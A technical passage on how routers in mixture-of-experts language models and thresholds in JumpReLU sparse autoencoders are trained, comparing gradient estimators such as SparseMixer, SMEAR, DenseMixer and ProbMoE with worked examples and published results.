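| D | 0.1 | −1 | 1.21 | +0.048 | +0.074 |

The router picks expert A, which gives y = 0.4 and a loss of 0.36. Expert B would have given y = 0.9 and a loss of 0.01. Ordinary training still raises A's score and lowers B's score more than any other expert's, because raising A's weight reduces the loss and the softmax can raise one weight only by lowering the others. The gradients don't depend on B's output.

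The missing part is the boundary term, which comes from tokens that tip from one expert to another. Suppose that raising B's score by 0.01 moves one token in a thousand from A to B, and that both experts have a weight of 0.35 when they tie. The loss on each of these tokens falls from 0.4225 to 0.0025, so the average loss falls by 0.00042. That is a slope of −0.042, and the router never receives it. (Sparse autoencoders with top-k selection leave out the same term.)

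If the router samples expert i with probability πᵢ instead of always taking the top expert, backpropagation omits part of the gradient even for a single token. The missing part equals πᵢ times the difference between expert i's loss and the average loss, and the last column of the table lists its values. For B, the best expert, it is −0.137. The part that backpropagation computes averages +0.013 for B, so using it alone gives B's gradient the wrong sign.

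The router can still learn something about B from similar tokens that it sent there earlier, because the same matrix scores every token. But an expert that the router rarely chooses also gets little training, so its output may stay poor and the router may go on avoiding it. Engineers usually counter this with a load-balancing loss. A common version is

N Σⱼ cⱼ π̄ⱼ,

where cⱼ is the share of choices that went to expert j, treated as a constant, and π̄ⱼ is its average weight. Training then lowers the weights of overused experts. This keeps all the experts in use, but it contains no information about which expert would handle a given token best.

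### Four estimators against known task labels

Muqeeth, Liu and Raffel (2023), in *Soft Merging of Experts with Adaptive Routing*, suspected that gradient estimation was why learned routers often do no better than simple rules. They tested this on two problems where a person can write down a good rule. They fine-tuned T5, a language model, on eight language-understanding datasets from the GLUE collection, and adapted the image classifier ResNet-18 to DomainNet, which shows the same 345 kinds of object in six styles, such as paintings and quick drawings. They added small experts to each network, eight per routing block in T5 and six per block in ResNet-18, and routed each whole example to one expert.

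The routers were trained with four estimators. The score-function estimator had a learned baseline and a bonus for varied choices. Straight-through Gumbel-softmax started at a temperature of 10 and lowered it during training. Top-k used the ordinary gradient with k = 1. DSelect-k replaced the choice with a smooth polynomial function and added a penalty that pushed the router towards a single expert.

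For comparison, one router sent each example to an expert assigned to its task or style, and another used a fixed random assignment of examples to experts. Muqeeth and colleagues also proposed SMEAR, which averages the experts' parameters, weighted by the router's probabilities, and runs the single merged expert. Because SMEAR makes no discrete choice, backpropagation gives the exact gradient, including the effect of every expert. SMEAR adds little computation when the router routes once per example. If it routed every token separately, as in most language models, it would need about as much computation as running all the experts.

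The table gives average scores and standard deviations over five runs.

| Routing | GLUE | DomainNet |
|---|---|---|
| Score function | 80.0 ± 0.8 | 60.0 ± 0.1 |
| Straight-through Gumbel-softmax | 77.9 ± 0.4 | 58.5 ± 0.2 |
| Top-k | 78.2 ± 0.9 | 60.0 ± 0.1 |
| DSelect-k | unstable | 59.3 ± 0.2 |
| Known task or style | 78.5 ± 1.2 | 61.4 ± 0.1 |
| Fixed random | 66.9 ± 0.9 | 52.4 ± 0.1 |
| One expert for everything | 78.4 ± 1.1 | 59.0 ± 0.1 |
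| SMEAR | 81.6 ± 1.0 | 62.0 ± 0.1 |

The rows for the score function and straight-through Gumbel-softmax come closest to a matched comparison. Both methods sample an expert during training and use the likeliest one at test time, although only the score function has the bonus for variety. The score function, which is unbiased, scores 2.1 points higher on GLUE and 1.5 points higher on DomainNet. The straight-through version here is also weaker than the one in the opening section. It multiplies the chosen expert's output by a factor that equals 1 but carries a gradient, so the router still learns nothing about the other experts' outputs.

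SMEAR's lead is less clear evidence about gradients, because SMEAR also changes the forward pass and much of its advantage on GLUE came from expert dropout, which randomly switches off experts during training. Muqeeth and colleagues used dropout for SMEAR and top-k but not for the score function or straight-through Gumbel-softmax, because it lowered those two methods' scores or failed to improve them. In a single run of each method without dropout, SMEAR scored 80.2 on GLUE and the score function scored 79.8. On DomainNet, SMEAR still led by 2.2 points.

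The routers also used their experts differently. In T5, one SMEAR router gave most datasets their own expert but shared experts among three datasets that involve comparing pairs of sentences. Another sent most datasets to the same expert. On DomainNet, the score function, straight-through Gumbel-softmax and DSelect-k mostly sent everything to one expert. Top-k spread examples evenly across experts in the early layers and used a single expert in the last. On GLUE, the gradient estimators sent everything to one expert in some layers and used about three of the eight in others.

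SMEAR scored better than the straight-through model and its routing was more varied, which suggests that the six image styles need some separate processing, though someone who examined only the straight-through model might conclude the opposite. Quick drawings got an expert of their own with every gradient estimator, and SMEAR sent them to two particular experts. A pattern that appears across estimators is much more likely to reflect the data. Muqeeth and colleagues describe these patterns from plots rather than measuring them, so it is uncertain how much the patterns vary between random seeds.

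### Restoring the missing part without running every expert

Liu, Gao and Chen (2023), in *Sparse Backpropagation for MoE Training*, try to estimate the missing part from the chosen expert alone. Their method, SparseMixer, samples an expert during training. Write g(y) for the loss when the layer outputs y. The missing part of the gradient is Σᵢ g(πᵢEᵢ)∇πᵢ. As with any constant baseline, subtracting g(0) leaves it unchanged:

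Σᵢ [g(πᵢEᵢ) − g(0)] ∇πᵢ.

Each bracket now compares one expert with an output of zero instead of with the other experts, so estimating it requires only that expert's output. The simplest estimate extrapolates linearly from the slope at πᵢEᵢ. On average, this equals the part of the gradient that ordinary backpropagation already computes. So if the loss were linear in the layer's output, the gradient from ordinary training with sampled experts would have the right direction and half the right size. This may help explain why neglecting half of the gradient does so little harm in practice.

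This argument can fail when the loss is curved, as it does for expert B in the example. SparseMixer therefore uses the slope at the halfway point, πᵢEᵢ/2, which is exact for quadratic losses and gives the correct −0.137 for B. To get that slope, it must halve the expert's output in the forward pass. Because this trains experts on outputs they never produce at test time, SparseMixer does it only when the sampled expert isn't the one with the highest weight.

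Liu, Gao and Chen added SparseMixer to the Switch Transformer, a standard design that runs one expert per token. On English–German translation with two experts, the BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations, rose from 28.17 to 28.72. With sixteen experts it rose from 27.81 to 28.08, still below the 28.33 of a model without experts. Training with SparseMixer took 40 to 50% fewer updates to reach the same training loss, and each update took no longer.

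The comparison with the Switch Transformer doesn't fully isolate the gradient estimator, because SparseMixer also samples experts differently and adds a learned scale to their outputs. In a separate test without that scale, the halfway slope trained better than the ordinary one. Liu, Gao and Chen conclude that SparseMixer gives "properly trained expert routing", but their evidence is the loss and the test scores, which don't show which tokens went to which experts. The routing could have changed a lot or hardly at all.

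### GRIN and the subject-matter heatmaps

The GRIN model uses a later version, SparseMixer-v2, which samples two experts per token and uses a more accurate approximation. In a controlled comparison, Liu, Wang and colleagues trained two models with 16 experts of 0.9 billion parameters on 2.5 trillion tokens. One used SparseMixer-v2 and the other the conventional gradient. The conventional model was ahead for the first 0.5 trillion tokens and then fell behind, so a short experiment would have wrongly favored it. The researchers suspect that random sampling slows learning at the start.

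Liu, Wang and colleagues compared the GRIN recipe with a conventional one at the full size, with 4 trillion training tokens. GRIN scored 77.4 against 75.1 on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams in 57 subjects, and 89.5 against 79.1 on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. The recipes also differed in their load-balancing loss and several training settings, so the researchers call the comparison "semi-controlled".

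For each MMLU subject, they then counted how often each expert in each layer of the two large models was active, which gave 512 numbers per model, and compared these counts between subjects. With the GRIN recipe, routing for science and mathematics subjects clearly differed from routing for the humanities and most social sciences. Econometrics and formal logic were exceptions, and were close to the sciences, as one would expect. With the conventional recipe, routing was much the same across all subjects.

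Both models learned from the same text, but an analyst would conclude that experts specialise by subject in only one of them. The gradient estimator could explain this difference, but so, equally, could the load-balancing loss. The conventional recipe balanced the experts on each processor's share of the data, while GRIN balanced them across all processors. The two smaller models would provide a better test of the estimator because both used the global balancing loss, but the published heatmaps are for the larger pair.

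### Sending a gradient to every expert

DenseMixer, a method for fine-tuning already trained models, uses only the top k experts' outputs in the forward pass but applies the straight-through estimator to the selection. The sum in the router's gradient then covers all N experts instead of only those in S. In the four-expert example, this gives A a slope of +0.096 and B −0.648, so training correctly moves towards B. However, training has to compute every expert's output, and the gradient still extrapolates from the slope at the current output, so it can be wrong when the loss curves.

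ProbMoE treats the choice of experts as a random draw of a whole set. Each expert has its own probability pᵢ = 1/(1 + e^−zᵢ), and the chance of drawing a particular set S of k experts is

P(S) = (1/Zₖ) × (product of pᵢ over experts in S) × (product of 1 − pᵢ over the others),

where Zₖ makes the chances of all sets of size k sum to one. Zhao and colleagues compute Zₖ exactly in about N × k steps, and from it the marginal mⱼ, the probability that the drawn set includes expert j. The forward pass uses the drawn set. With dⱼ equal to 1 if expert j is in the set and 0 otherwise, the weight of expert j is

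(stopgrad(dⱼ − mⱼ) + mⱼ) πⱼ.

The gradient therefore passes through the marginals as well as the softmax weights. Raising one expert's score lowers the others' marginals because the set has a fixed size.

It is unclear how many experts Zhao and colleagues' method must run to compute the router's gradient. Their formula includes the outputs of all N experts, but they also say that each forward pass runs only the k experts in the drawn set. If only those outputs are available, the router still learns nothing from the other experts on that token. It could learn about them only by drawing them at other times, as with any router that samples.

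Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned the open models OLMoE and Qwen1.5-MoE. OLMoE uses 8 of 64 experts, while Qwen1.5-MoE uses 4 of 60 plus 4 that are always active. The table gives scores on GSM8K and a translation task.

| Router training | OLMoE, mathematics | OLMoE, translation | Qwen, mathematics | Qwen, translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (router frozen) | 44.9 | 28.3 | 53.4 | 32.8 |
| Conventional | 45.9 | 27.6 | 53.3 | 30.0 |
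| DenseMixer | 47.0 | 30.3 | 55.0 | 33.8 |
| ProbMoE | 50.2 | 31.6 | 53.3 | 39.2 |

Across five fine-tuning tasks and two models, a frozen router beat conventional router training in six of the ten cases, so in fine-tuning the conventional gradient is often no better than no gradient. SparseMixer did far worse, scoring 1.3 on mathematics with Qwen. Zhao and colleagues took that result from the public DenseMixer code. It may be due more to switching methods after pretraining than to SparseMixer itself, because Qwen's experts were pretrained without sampled routing or halved outputs.

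He, Ding and colleagues (2026) also tested DenseMixer, as a baseline for their own method, in *Preserving Long-Tailed Expert Information in Mixture-of-Experts Tuning*. When the models were trained on 7,000 mathematics problems, DenseMixer raised Qwen1.5-MoE's average score from 56.4 to 60.0 and that of gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, from 80.1 to 80.7. They criticise DenseMixer's gradient as biased and noisy, and their own method scores higher still. But their method also keeps some experts permanently active and changes how the router selects the rest, so its lead doesn't show how much harm the bias does.

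Zhao and colleagues ran a cleaner test on OLMoE, varying the forward and backward passes separately with three seeds for each combination. When the forward pass drew experts at random, the gradient through the marginals gave 50.2% on GSM8K (standard deviation 0.1 points) and DenseMixer's gradient gave 46.6% (0.4 points). The forward pass was the same in both cases, so the backward pass clearly changed the result.

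The causes of the differences in routing are harder to identify. On the translation task with Qwen, ProbMoE spread its choices more evenly than either conventional training or DenseMixer. The four busiest experts in each layer handled a smaller share of the tokens, and each token's routing probability was spread over more experts. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the gradient through the marginals. However, DenseMixer and conventional training have the same forward pass but different gradients, and both gave highly concentrated routing. When the trained OLMoE models could use anywhere from four to eight experts per token, the conventional one used 5.0 on average and the DenseMixer one 5.3. A denser gradient alone therefore changed concentration little, and ProbMoE's random sampling may account for much of the difference. Measuring concentration in all four combinations of the forward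 and backward passes would settle this.

### The router in a trillion-parameter model

Straight-through routing has also reached the largest scale. The Intern-S1-Pro Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory describe, in *Intern-S1-Pro* (2026), a scientific model with a trillion parameters, which they made by adding experts to a smaller model. The new router needed to learn quickly, so they gave it a denser gradient. The forward pass uses the chosen weights after rescaling them to sum to one, written p̃ᵢ. The backward pass uses a full softmax over all the experts, pᵢ, computed at temperature τ:

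stopgrad(p̃ᵢ) + pᵢ − stopgrad(pᵢ).

With ordinary rescaled weights, the score of an unchosen expert has no effect on the output and gets no gradient at all. Here every score gets one on every token. But the sum in the gradient still includes only the chosen experts:

∂L/∂zⱼ = Σ (∂L/∂p̂ᵢ) ∂pᵢ/∂zⱼ, summed over the experts i in S,

where p̂ᵢ is the combined weight above. For an unchosen expert j, this works out as −pⱼ/τ times a number that is the same for all unchosen experts. A token therefore raises all their scores or lowers them all, in proportion to their probabilities. If one of them would have solved the problem and another would have ruined the output, the gradient does not distinguish them. The estimator updates more of the router without restoring the boundary term.

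The team report strong benchmark scores for the whole model, but those scores reflect many changes at once and don't isolate the estimator's contribution. The model also uses grouped routing. Its experts form eight groups, and the router must choose exactly one from each, so the architecture guarantees that the groups are used evenly, which keeps the work on the processors equal. Each group began with copies of the old model's most-used experts, so similar experts in different groups may simply share an origin. When the team instead gave each group of a smaller model different starting experts, its score fell by more than 20 points after 2,000 training steps.

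### Same loss, different numbers of experts

In *How Sparse Probability Maps Shape Mixture-of-Experts Routing*, Brogueira, Treviso and Couceiro (2026) changed only the function that turns scores into weights. Softmax gives every expert a positive weight. The alternatives can give an expert a weight of exactly zero, so a token may use only one of its two chosen experts.

The simplest alternative is sparsemax. It subtracts a constant τ from every score, replaces negative results with zero, and sets τ so that the resulting weights sum to one. For scores of 1.2, 0.7, 0.1 and −0.4, τ is 0.45 and the weights are 0.75, 0.25, 0 and 0. Softmax would give 0.47, 0.28, 0.16 and 0.09. Sparsemax gives all the weight to one expert when the top two scores differ by 1 or more. Normmax-2 does so at the same difference, but divides the weight more evenly among the experts it keeps. 1.5-entmax lies between softmax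 and sparsemax, and gives all the weight to one expert when the difference is 2 or more.

Language models with 300 million and 1 billion parameters were trained on 10 billion tokens, using the same data, random seed and load-balancing coefficient for every map. The table gives results for the larger models, which had four mixture-of-experts layers with 27 experts each and chose two per token. "Unused weight" is the average share of the router's probability that went to unchosen experts. The last column shows how much the loss rose when the finished model used eight experts instead of two.

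| Map | Validation loss (nats) | Unused weight | Tokens using one expert | Rise with eight experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 3.232 | 66% | 0% | 0.582 |
| 1.5-entmax | 3.240 | 46% | 0.05% | 0.250 |
| Sparsemax | 3.242 | 15% | 6.9% | 0.021 |
| Normmax-2 | 3.244 | 25% | 21.3% | 0.064 |

All four losses are within 0.012 nats of each other, too close to rank the maps with one run each. But the share of tokens that used a single expert ranges from none to more than a fifth. The pattern was similar in the smaller models, where the share reached 23.1% with normmax-2. An estimate of how many experts language needs, based on this share in one model, would therefore depend on the map.

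The share of tokens sent to one expert depends on both the map and the router's scores, which adapt to the map during training. In the softmax model, 7.8% of the gaps between the top two scores were at least 2, so 1.5-entmax would have sent 7.8% of tokens to one expert on the same scores. The router trained with 1.5-entmax learned less spread-out scores, and only 0.05% of its gaps reached 2. Given identical scores, sparsemax and normmax-2 always assign a token the same number of experts, one or two, so the threefold difference between their shares comes entirely from the scores their routers learned.

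Gradients may have helped produce these scores. Once the gap passes 1, sparsemax and normmax-2 give constant weights of 1 and 0, and the router gets no gradient from that token. Only updates from other tokens can then give the second expert a nonzero weight again. Brogueira and colleagues found that the gaps in both models clustered near 1, as this would predict, though they say their analysis does not identify the cause of the smaller scores.

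Changing the map changes both the forward pass and the gradient, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the estimator. It does show that you can tell little about routing from the loss. The share of tokens using one expert also varied with depth within a single model. In the normmax-2 model, it was 54% in the first mixture-of-experts layer and 7% in the last.

### Do experts have subjects?

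Interpretability researchers disagree about what expert use reveals. Liu, Wang and colleagues take their heatmaps as a sign that GRIN's experts have "highly-specialized" knowledge. Two papers from 2026 question whether people can label what experts do.

Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, argue that routing follows the geometry of hidden states because a router is a matrix P. The scores of two hidden states h₁ and h₂ therefore differ by P(h₁ − h₂). If the hidden states are close in the directions P uses, their scores are close too, and the router tends to pick the same experts. Very different hidden states can also get similar scores. They confirmed this pattern in five finished models.

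The experts a model used were hard to match to human categories. Different models answering the same mathematics question shared about 60% of their experts, no more than they shared on entirely different questions. In deeper layers, input texts on unrelated subjects could activate almost the same experts. Wang and colleagues conclude that explaining what experts do is at least as hard as explaining hidden states, which is an open problem in ordinary models too.

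Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026), in *RouterInterp*, are more optimistic. They propose that each expert handles several unrelated topics, each of which a person can understand. For every expert in one layer of gpt-oss-20b and one of OLMoE, they found the 20 sparse-autoencoder latents that best predicted whether the router would choose it. They had a language model describe each latent, and sorted the descriptions into about 50 clusters by meaning. An expert's 20 latents would fall into one cluster if it had a single subject, and into about 16.6 if the latents were random. The averages were 11.3 for gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 for OLMoE.

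Experts are more coherent than chance, but far from having one subject each. Combining the descriptions also helped to predict the routing. On gpt-oss-20b, predictions based on the combined descriptions scored 0.49, compared with 0.30 for predictions from descriptions based on which tokens each expert received. The sparse autoencoder also makes discrete choices, so the method inherits any faults in the latents.

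These two accounts can both be true. Two unrelated topics may lie close together in the few directions that the router uses, and one expert would then handle both. Experts with a single recognisable function also exist. Some of SMEAR's experts handled one dataset, and a designer can always assign an expert to a task by hand, so the disagreement is about what ordinary training produces.

Neither paper tests whether its conclusion depends on the router's gradient. Wang and colleagues compared five existing models and Lasy and colleagues compared two, but these models differ in their data, size and other training choices. The geometric argument holds for any matrix P, but training determines both P and the hidden states, so the gradient could still affect the result. GRIN and its conventional counterpart both have linear routers, but only GRIN separated the sciences from the humanities.

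### Load balancing as a rival explanation

A load-balancing loss could produce these differences without any help from the gradient estimator. Wang and colleagues show how with a simple model. Suppose that every hidden state in a batch is μ + ξᵢ, where μ is the part that the tokens share and ξᵢ averages to zero. When scores are small, the softmax is nearly linear, so expert e's average weight is about

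1/N + (score of μ for expert e − average score of μ)/N.

Equal use requires every expert to have the same score for μ, so the router must ignore whatever the tokens in the batch have in common. In a small batch drawn mostly from medical documents, that includes their medical subject matter, so the loss trains the router to ignore it.

Wang and colleagues offer this as an explanation for a 2025 finding by Qiu and colleagues that specialisation disappeared when training balanced the load on experts within small batches instead of across large ones. Lasy and colleagues give a related argument for why experts handle unrelated topics. If a small batch covers only a few subjects and the balancing loss spreads it over all the experts, tokens on the same subject must go to different experts. But they note that OLMoE, one of their two models, was trained with batches of 4 million tokens, which weakens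 the explanation for that model.

The same argument fits the GRIN heatmaps. The conventional recipe balanced experts on each processor's data and gave similar routing for every subject, while the GRIN recipe balanced them globally and gave routing that varied by subject. Given Qiu and colleagues' finding, this difference would be expected even if SparseMixer-v2 had no effect. For now, load balancing explains the difference at least as well as the estimator does.

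Load balancing can't explain the differences that Muqeeth and colleagues saw, because they used no load-balancing loss. The collapse to one expert in their experiments must come from the estimator or the changes that accompanied it. Their results and GRIN's are therefore compatible with both the estimator and load balancing having an effect. They are also compatible with a balancing loss hiding some of the effect of a poor estimator by forcing every expert into use.

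Brogueira and colleagues wondered whether sparsemax used experts unevenly because an expert with zero weight gets no gradient from the balancing loss. To test this, they used softmax weights in that loss for two of their smaller models and left the forward pass unchanged. Softmax gives every expert a nonzero weight, and so a balancing gradient, but use became less even. The coefficient of variation (the standard deviation of the experts' loads divided by their average) rose from 0.43 to 0.64 with sparsemax. The share of tokens using one expert fell from 9.6% to 7.9%.

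### Claims about particular experts

The training method matters most when someone claims that particular experts are responsible for a behaviour, such as refusing dangerous requests. If switching off those experts stopped the refusals, that would show that the model depends on them to refuse. It wouldn't show that safety training naturally concentrates refusals in a few experts, because a router trained on the same data by a different method might spread them over many. In that case, a safety method that relied on a few experts handling refusals would fail on the second model.

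Counts of how often experts are active are weaker evidence, even for a single model. When He and colleagues removed the least-used quarter of the experts from gpt-oss-20b and DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite, performance fell by more than 10%. An expert rarely active on dangerous requests may still matter for the answer. Wang and colleagues found that the experts active while a model reads a prompt don't predict those it uses while writing its reply, so measurements on prompts alone could miss the experts that produce a refusal.

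To separate the estimator's effect from other causes, researchers could train routers with two gradient estimators, using several seeds for each and keeping the forward pass and balancing loss the same. They would have to match experts across models by function, because expert numbering is arbitrary. If switching off the matched experts stopped refusals in every model, the location of the refusal behaviour would not depend on the estimator. If the location varied more between estimators than between seeds, it would depend partly on the estimator.

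## Sparse autoencoders with learned thresholds

Lasy and colleagues described experts using latents from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network trained on the activations of the model being studied. Language models seem to represent concepts as directions in activation space, and to represent many more concepts than they have dimensions. The directions therefore overlap, and a single unit often responds to several unrelated concepts. An SAE is meant to separate the concepts by rewriting each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) gives the example of the token "Canada", whose activation might be a sum of directions for "country", "North America", "noun" and "starts with C".

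Interpretability researchers use latents to trace how a model computes an answer, and sometimes turn a latent up or down to steer the model. Many use SAEs that someone else trained. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) released Gemma Scope, a set of SAEs for every layer of two Gemma 2 models. All of these SAEs learned their thresholds with the estimator described in this section.

The encoder gives each latent i a pre-activation,

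πᵢ(x) = wᵢ · x + bᵢ,

where x is the model's activation. An activation function turns πᵢ into the latent's output fᵢ, which is zero for most latents on any given input. The decoder then computes the reconstruction

x̂ = Σᵢ fᵢdᵢ + b_dec,

where dᵢ is the latent's dictionary direction. The loss is the squared error ‖x − x̂‖² plus λ times a sparsity penalty, and λ sets how much accuracy the SAE gives up to use fewer latents.

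Early SAEs used the ReLU activation function, which replaces negative pre-activations with zero, and an L1 penalty, the sum of the latents' outputs multiplied by a weight λ. Both have ordinary gradients, but the penalty makes the outputs too small. If a latent's direction has length 1 and its output f should equal a, the loss (a − f)² + λf is lowest at f = a − λ/2. Lowering the encoder's bias to silence weak, spurious activations also lowers the strong ones.

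### A threshold without a gradient

*Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) solves this with the JumpReLU function, which outputs its input πᵢ if πᵢ exceeds a threshold θᵢ and zero otherwise. Each latent learns its own threshold. The paper also replaces the L1 penalty with L0, the number of active latents. This penalizes weak and strong activations equally, so the outputs no longer shrink.

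The threshold determines only whether a latent is on, so backpropagation gives it no gradient, as with any hard threshold. The derivative of the expected loss with respect to the threshold comes entirely from the boundary term.

To derive this slope, take an input exactly at the threshold of latent i, and let r be the part of x that the other latents and b_dec fail to reconstruct. With the latent off, the error is ‖r‖². With it on, the error is ‖r − θᵢdᵢ‖² and the penalty rises by λ. Switching the latent off therefore raises the loss by

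2θᵢdᵢ · r − θᵢ²‖dᵢ‖² − λ.

Raising the threshold by a small amount δ switches the latent off for a share pᵢ(θᵢ)δ of the inputs, where pᵢ is the density of its pre-activations. The exact gradient is therefore

∂E[L]/∂θᵢ = (E[Iᵢ | πᵢ = θᵢ] − λ) pᵢ(θᵢ), with Iᵢ = 2θᵢdᵢ · (x − x̂).

Rajamanoharan and colleagues count a latent as half on when its input is exactly at the threshold, which makes Iᵢ equal to the first two terms of the previous line. The threshold should rise if the latents this would switch off reduce the error by less than they add to the penalty.

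### How the pseudo-derivative estimates this gradient

No input in a batch is likely to be exactly at the threshold, so the estimator uses inputs close to it. Rajamanoharan and colleagues define two pseudo-derivatives, one for the JumpReLU and one for the step function H that counts active latents:

∂JumpReLU/∂θ := −(θ/ε) K((π − θ)/ε)
∂H/∂θ := −(1/ε) K((π − θ)/ε).

K is a kernel, a bump with area 1. Here it is a rectangle, equal to 1 within half a unit of zero and 0 elsewhere. The bandwidth ε is the width of the resulting window around the threshold.

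The proof that this works takes two steps. The slope of the squared error with respect to fᵢ is −2dᵢ · (x − x̂), which equals −Iᵢ/θᵢ. Multiplying it by the first pseudo-derivative, and adding λ times the second, gives the gradient for one input:

(−Iᵢ/θᵢ)(−θᵢK/ε) − λK/ε = (Iᵢ − λ)K/ε.

Averaged over a batch of N inputs, this is

(1/(Nε)) Σₐ (Iᵢ(xₐ) − λ) K((πᵢ(xₐ) − θᵢ)/ε).

This is a kernel density estimate. It sums Iᵢ − λ over the inputs inside the window and divides by Nε, and it approaches the exact gradient as the window narrows and the batch grows. The pseudo-derivative therefore estimates a well-defined quantity here, even though it looks arbitrary.

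The estimate can recover the whole jump in the loss from slopes because the window covers both sides of the threshold. Iᵢ is too large by θᵢ²‖dᵢ‖² just below the threshold, where the latent is off, and too small by the same amount just above it, where the latent is on, so the two errors cancel. ReinMax is exact for quadratic losses for the same reason.

### Choosing the bandwidth

A small example shows the problem with a bandwidth that is too wide or too narrow. Let x be drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and let a single latent output x if x exceeds θ and 0 otherwise. The loss is λ = 0.25 when the latent is on, because the reconstruction is perfect and only the sparsity penalty remains, and x² when the latent is off. The exact gradient of the expected loss with respect to θ is θ² − 0.25, which is zero at the best threshold, θ = 0.5.

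With the rectangular kernel, the average estimate is θ² − θε/4 − 0.25. The table shows this average at θ = 0.6, where the exact gradient is 0.110. It also shows the estimate's standard deviation for a batch of 1,000 inputs and the threshold at which training would settle.

| Bandwidth ε | Inputs in the window | Average estimate | Standard deviation | Resting threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 400 | 0.050 | 0.015 | 0.5525 |
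| 0.04 | 40 | 0.104 | 0.058 | 0.5050 |
| 0.004 | 4 | 0.109 | 0.188 | 0.5005 |

The widest window gives a steady estimate, but one less than half the size of the true gradient. The window includes inputs well below the threshold, which are smaller than those at the threshold, so the estimator underestimates the latent's contribution at the threshold and the learned threshold ends up too high. As a result, about a tenth of the inputs that should activate the latent no longer do. The narrowest window has almost no bias, but its noise is larger than the gradient, so many batches would push the threshold the wrong way.

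Rajamanoharan and colleagues tried several bandwidths and chose 0.001, after rescaling the model's activations to a mean squared length of 1. A bandwidth this narrow makes the gradient estimates very noisy. In the comments on *JumpReLU SAEs Early Access to Gemma 2 SAEs*, the post announcing their paper, a member of the team wrote that hardly any of the 4,096 inputs in a batch fall inside the window, even for the most frequently active latents. Training still worked, probably because each step moves the threshold so little that the noise averages out. The team member also suspected that one bandwidth is too narrow for some latents and too wide for others.

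### The encoder misses its own boundary term

Encoder weights also move inputs across the threshold. Raising a latent's bias bᵢ by 0.01 switches on the same inputs as lowering its threshold by 0.01. The exact gradient for bᵢ therefore contains the boundary term for θᵢ with its sign reversed, and the gradient for the weights wᵢ contains

−E[(Iᵢ − λ)x | πᵢ = θᵢ] pᵢ(θᵢ).

In Rajamanoharan and colleagues' published code, the encoder's gradient uses only the activation function's ordinary slope, 1 for active latents and 0 for inactive ones, and the L0 penalty contributes no gradient to the encoder. They argue that this need not be a problem, since the encoder can be trained for reconstruction while the threshold controls sparsity.

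The encoder's missing boundary term contains information that the threshold's gradient doesn't. Suppose that half the inputs at a latent's threshold belong to group A, for which switching the latent on lowers the loss by 0.2, and half to group B, for which it raises the loss by 0.2. These effects cancel in the threshold's gradient, so the threshold stays where it is. They don't cancel in the encoder's boundary term, because each is multiplied by its own input x. Including that term would turn the encoder towards group A and away from group B. Omitting it could therefore affect which concept a latent detects, as well as how readily it switches on.

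In the same comments, the team member said that they had also tried pseudo-derivatives for the other parameters, and that this worked less well than using them only for the threshold. They didn't publish the results, so we can't tell how large the difference was or whether the dictionaries changed.

### ProLU, an earlier variant

ProLU, an activation function that appeared a few months before *Jumping Ahead*, outputs a positive input m unchanged if m + b is above zero, and outputs zero otherwise. With a negative b, this is a JumpReLU with threshold −b. Its developer trained it with an L1 penalty and tried two artificial gradients for b. When the latent is active, the first gradient is 1 and the second is m. The second version also changes the gradient for m from 1 to 1 + m.

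Neither gradient estimates the boundary term. Both depend on every active input, however far above the threshold, but not on the inputs just below it. In the example with one latent, the reconstruction is perfect for every active input, so the squared error's gradient with respect to b would be zero. If the encoder stayed fixed, the L1 penalty alone would raise the threshold until the latent never fired.

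In practice, the encoder adapts, and ProLU gave better reconstructions than an ordinary ReLU SAE at the same L0. Its developer suspected that the improvement might be because the made-up gradients happened to point towards a lower L0, rather than because of the activation function. Informal tests also suggested that using the made-up gradient only for b was much worse than using it for m as well, the opposite of what Rajamanoharan and colleagues found with their JumpReLU kernel. They left ProLU out of their experiments because earlier work had found its reconstructions less accurate than those of other recent SAEs.

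### Anthropic's recipe

In the January 2025 *Circuits Updates*, Conerly, Cunningham and colleagues published the recipe that Anthropic's interpretability team used for JumpReLU SAEs. They changed much more than the estimator, and said they had not tested all the choices separately.

| | Rajamanoharan and colleagues | Conerly and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Sparsity penalty | λ × number of active latents | λ Σ tanh(4fᵢ‖dᵢ‖) |
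| Penalty on inactive latents | None | Small "pre-act loss" |
| Parameters said to receive the pseudo-gradient | Thresholds only | All |
| Bandwidth | 0.001 | 2 |
| Scale of the activations | Mean squared length 1 | Mean length √n |
| Starting threshold | 0.001 | About 1.1 |
| Length of dictionary directions | Fixed at 1 | Free |
| λ reaches full strength after | 10,000 steps | The whole run |
| Batch size | 4,096 | 32,768 |

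The two recipes scale their data differently, so the 2,000-fold difference between their bandwidths overstates the real one. If the model's activations have n = 4,096 dimensions, √n is 64, so the second recipe's bandwidth of 2 corresponds to about 0.031 on the first recipe's scale, or about 31 times the first recipe's bandwidth. The second recipe's batch is also eight times as large, so each threshold gets its gradient from roughly 250 times as many inputs, provided that their density is similar. Its gradient estimate therefore has more bias but much less noise. The conversion is approximate because a latent with a longer dictionary direction can make the same contribution with a smaller pre-activation, which makes a fixed window relatively wider for that latent.

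Conerly and colleagues write that, unlike Rajamanoharan and colleagues, they let the gradient flow through the straight-through estimator to all parameters, but their published formulas don't match this. They give the derivative of the JumpReLU with respect to its input as 1 above the threshold and 0 below it, exactly as in the first recipe. Including the encoder's boundary term would add θ/ε to this derivative for inputs inside the window. With a threshold θ of 1.1 and a bandwidth ε of 2, the slope would then be 1.55 just above the threshold and 0.55 just below it.

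The sentence could instead refer to the new penalty. The number of active latents has no slope, but tanh does, so even under the printed formulas some of the sparsity gradient reaches the encoder. This gradient is very small for strongly active latents, because the slope of tanh(4f) falls from 4 at f = 0 to about 0.002 at f = 1.1. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's description of their implementation of the recipe gives a pseudo-derivative only for the threshold, which doesn't settle the question either. Finding out whether an SAE's encoder received its boundary term requires reading the code that trained it.

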